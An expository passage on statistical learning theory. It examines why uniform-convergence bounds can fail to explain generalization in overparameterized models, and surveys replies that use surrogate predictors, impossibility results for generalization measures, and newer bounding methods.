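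2. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 in the correct direction. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/q). For q = 1,024n this is 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 0.003% of new inputs.

3. On a training input, the noise also lines up with its own copy in the weights, which adds about 32. The total is about 36 in the correct direction, so the training error is zero.

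4. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the signal and the label. The total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong on every one of these examples.

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original. A bound that holds with probability at least 3/4 must therefore hold for both sets at once with probability at least 1/2. The class has to contain the classifier trained on the original set, which has a risk near 0 but an error rate of 1 on the reversed set, so any uniform bound must be close to 1. This is true even for the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that training produces.

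Norm-based bounds fail here for the same reason. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the Rademacher bound for linear models is about 1.9 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and its test error fell like n^(-1/2). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all these new points, although they have the same distribution as the training data.

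The argument concerns only two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute value of the gap. On the reversed set, the training error exceeds the risk, which is harmless. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided. The covering proofs in the earlier sections are also two-sided. The result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on the size of the weights.

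### Replies to the criticism

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different predictor, called a surrogate. For a trained model h and a surrogate Q,

R(h) − Rₙ(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − Rₙ(Q)] + [Rₙ(Q) − Rₙ(h)].

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle bracket. In the linear example, let Q be the trained classifier without its noise weights. Q uses only the sign of the signal, so it belongs to a class of two classifiers and makes no errors. The second and third brackets are zero, and the first is the 0.003% from step 2.

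Negrea and colleagues compare this with a proof that uses a single cover, where Q corresponds to the nearest centre. A covering proof needs every model to be close to its centre, but here only the trained model has to be close to Q. Showing this takes a separate argument about the algorithm and the data, which in the linear example is the noise calculation in step 2.

"In Defense of Uniform Convergence" bounds the risk of a trained predictor by comparing it with a surrogate. It applies this method to linear regression with more features than examples, where the trained predictor is the smallest-norm solution that fits all the data. No fixed class that contains this predictor with high probability has a small uniform gap, which is the largest difference between training error and risk within the class. The surrogate is fitted to the same data with the noise removed from the targets. Under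 conditions on the covariance of the features, the surrogates do belong to a class with a small uniform gap, and this gives a bound on the risk of the original predictor.

Nagarajan and Kolter anticipated part of this reply. They accept that the classifier without the noise weights has a good bound, but argue that such a bound does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues agree that uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

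The criticism is also compatible with the classical theorem that learnability and uniform convergence are equivalent for classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this theorem concerns learning under every distribution. Uniform convergence may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

### When can a bound be tight?

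Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no formula can accurately estimate the risk from the training set and the trained model alone if the class has VC dimension v and the sample has at most v/2 examples. In that case, any such formula is wrong by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

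Letting a formula depend on the training algorithm does not remove the difficulty. If an algorithm learns certain subsets of a rich class well, no formula can estimate its risk accurately for all distributions. For functions that compute whether a chosen set of input bits has an odd number of ones, the estimation error is at least 1/4. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that tight bounds need assumptions about both the algorithm and the distribution. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which existing bounds their theorems cover.

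These theorems concern problems that are too large to learn from n examples, and a problem with many parameters is not necessarily too large. The running example has an infinite-dimensional parameter, but with 10,000 examples there is a 95% probability that the training loss is within 0.134 of the risk for every θ in Θ at once. The training loss therefore estimates the risk fairly accurately for any algorithm and distribution, as long as the slope is limited.

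Held-out data are a much better way to measure the error of one finished network. With 10,000 test images, the margin is 0.014, as in the first section. Gastpar and colleagues object that such a measurement gives little insight into why the network generalises. A good theory should also predict what happens with a different width or more data.

Recent work suggests that it is difficult to draw conclusions about trained models from such bounds. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) studies bounds that measure how strongly the trained parameter depends on the data. For Lipschitz losses, some algorithm attains these bounds, so they cannot be improved for all algorithms at once, though a specific algorithm may have a tighter bound. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examine measures that researchers compute from trained networks to predict generalisation. Small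 changes in training, such as a different learning rate, barely affect the test error but can change whether a measure rises or falls as the sample grows.

Another approach is to verify stability by computer for a given algorithm and data set. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses reachability analysis, which computes a region guaranteed to contain every parameter that training could produce when the data change in a specified way. The method needs a constant number of training runs and no analytical assumptions about the algorithm. A further inequality converts the result for one sample into a bound on the expected gap. The bound can be informative only if the computed region is bounded, which the method checks.
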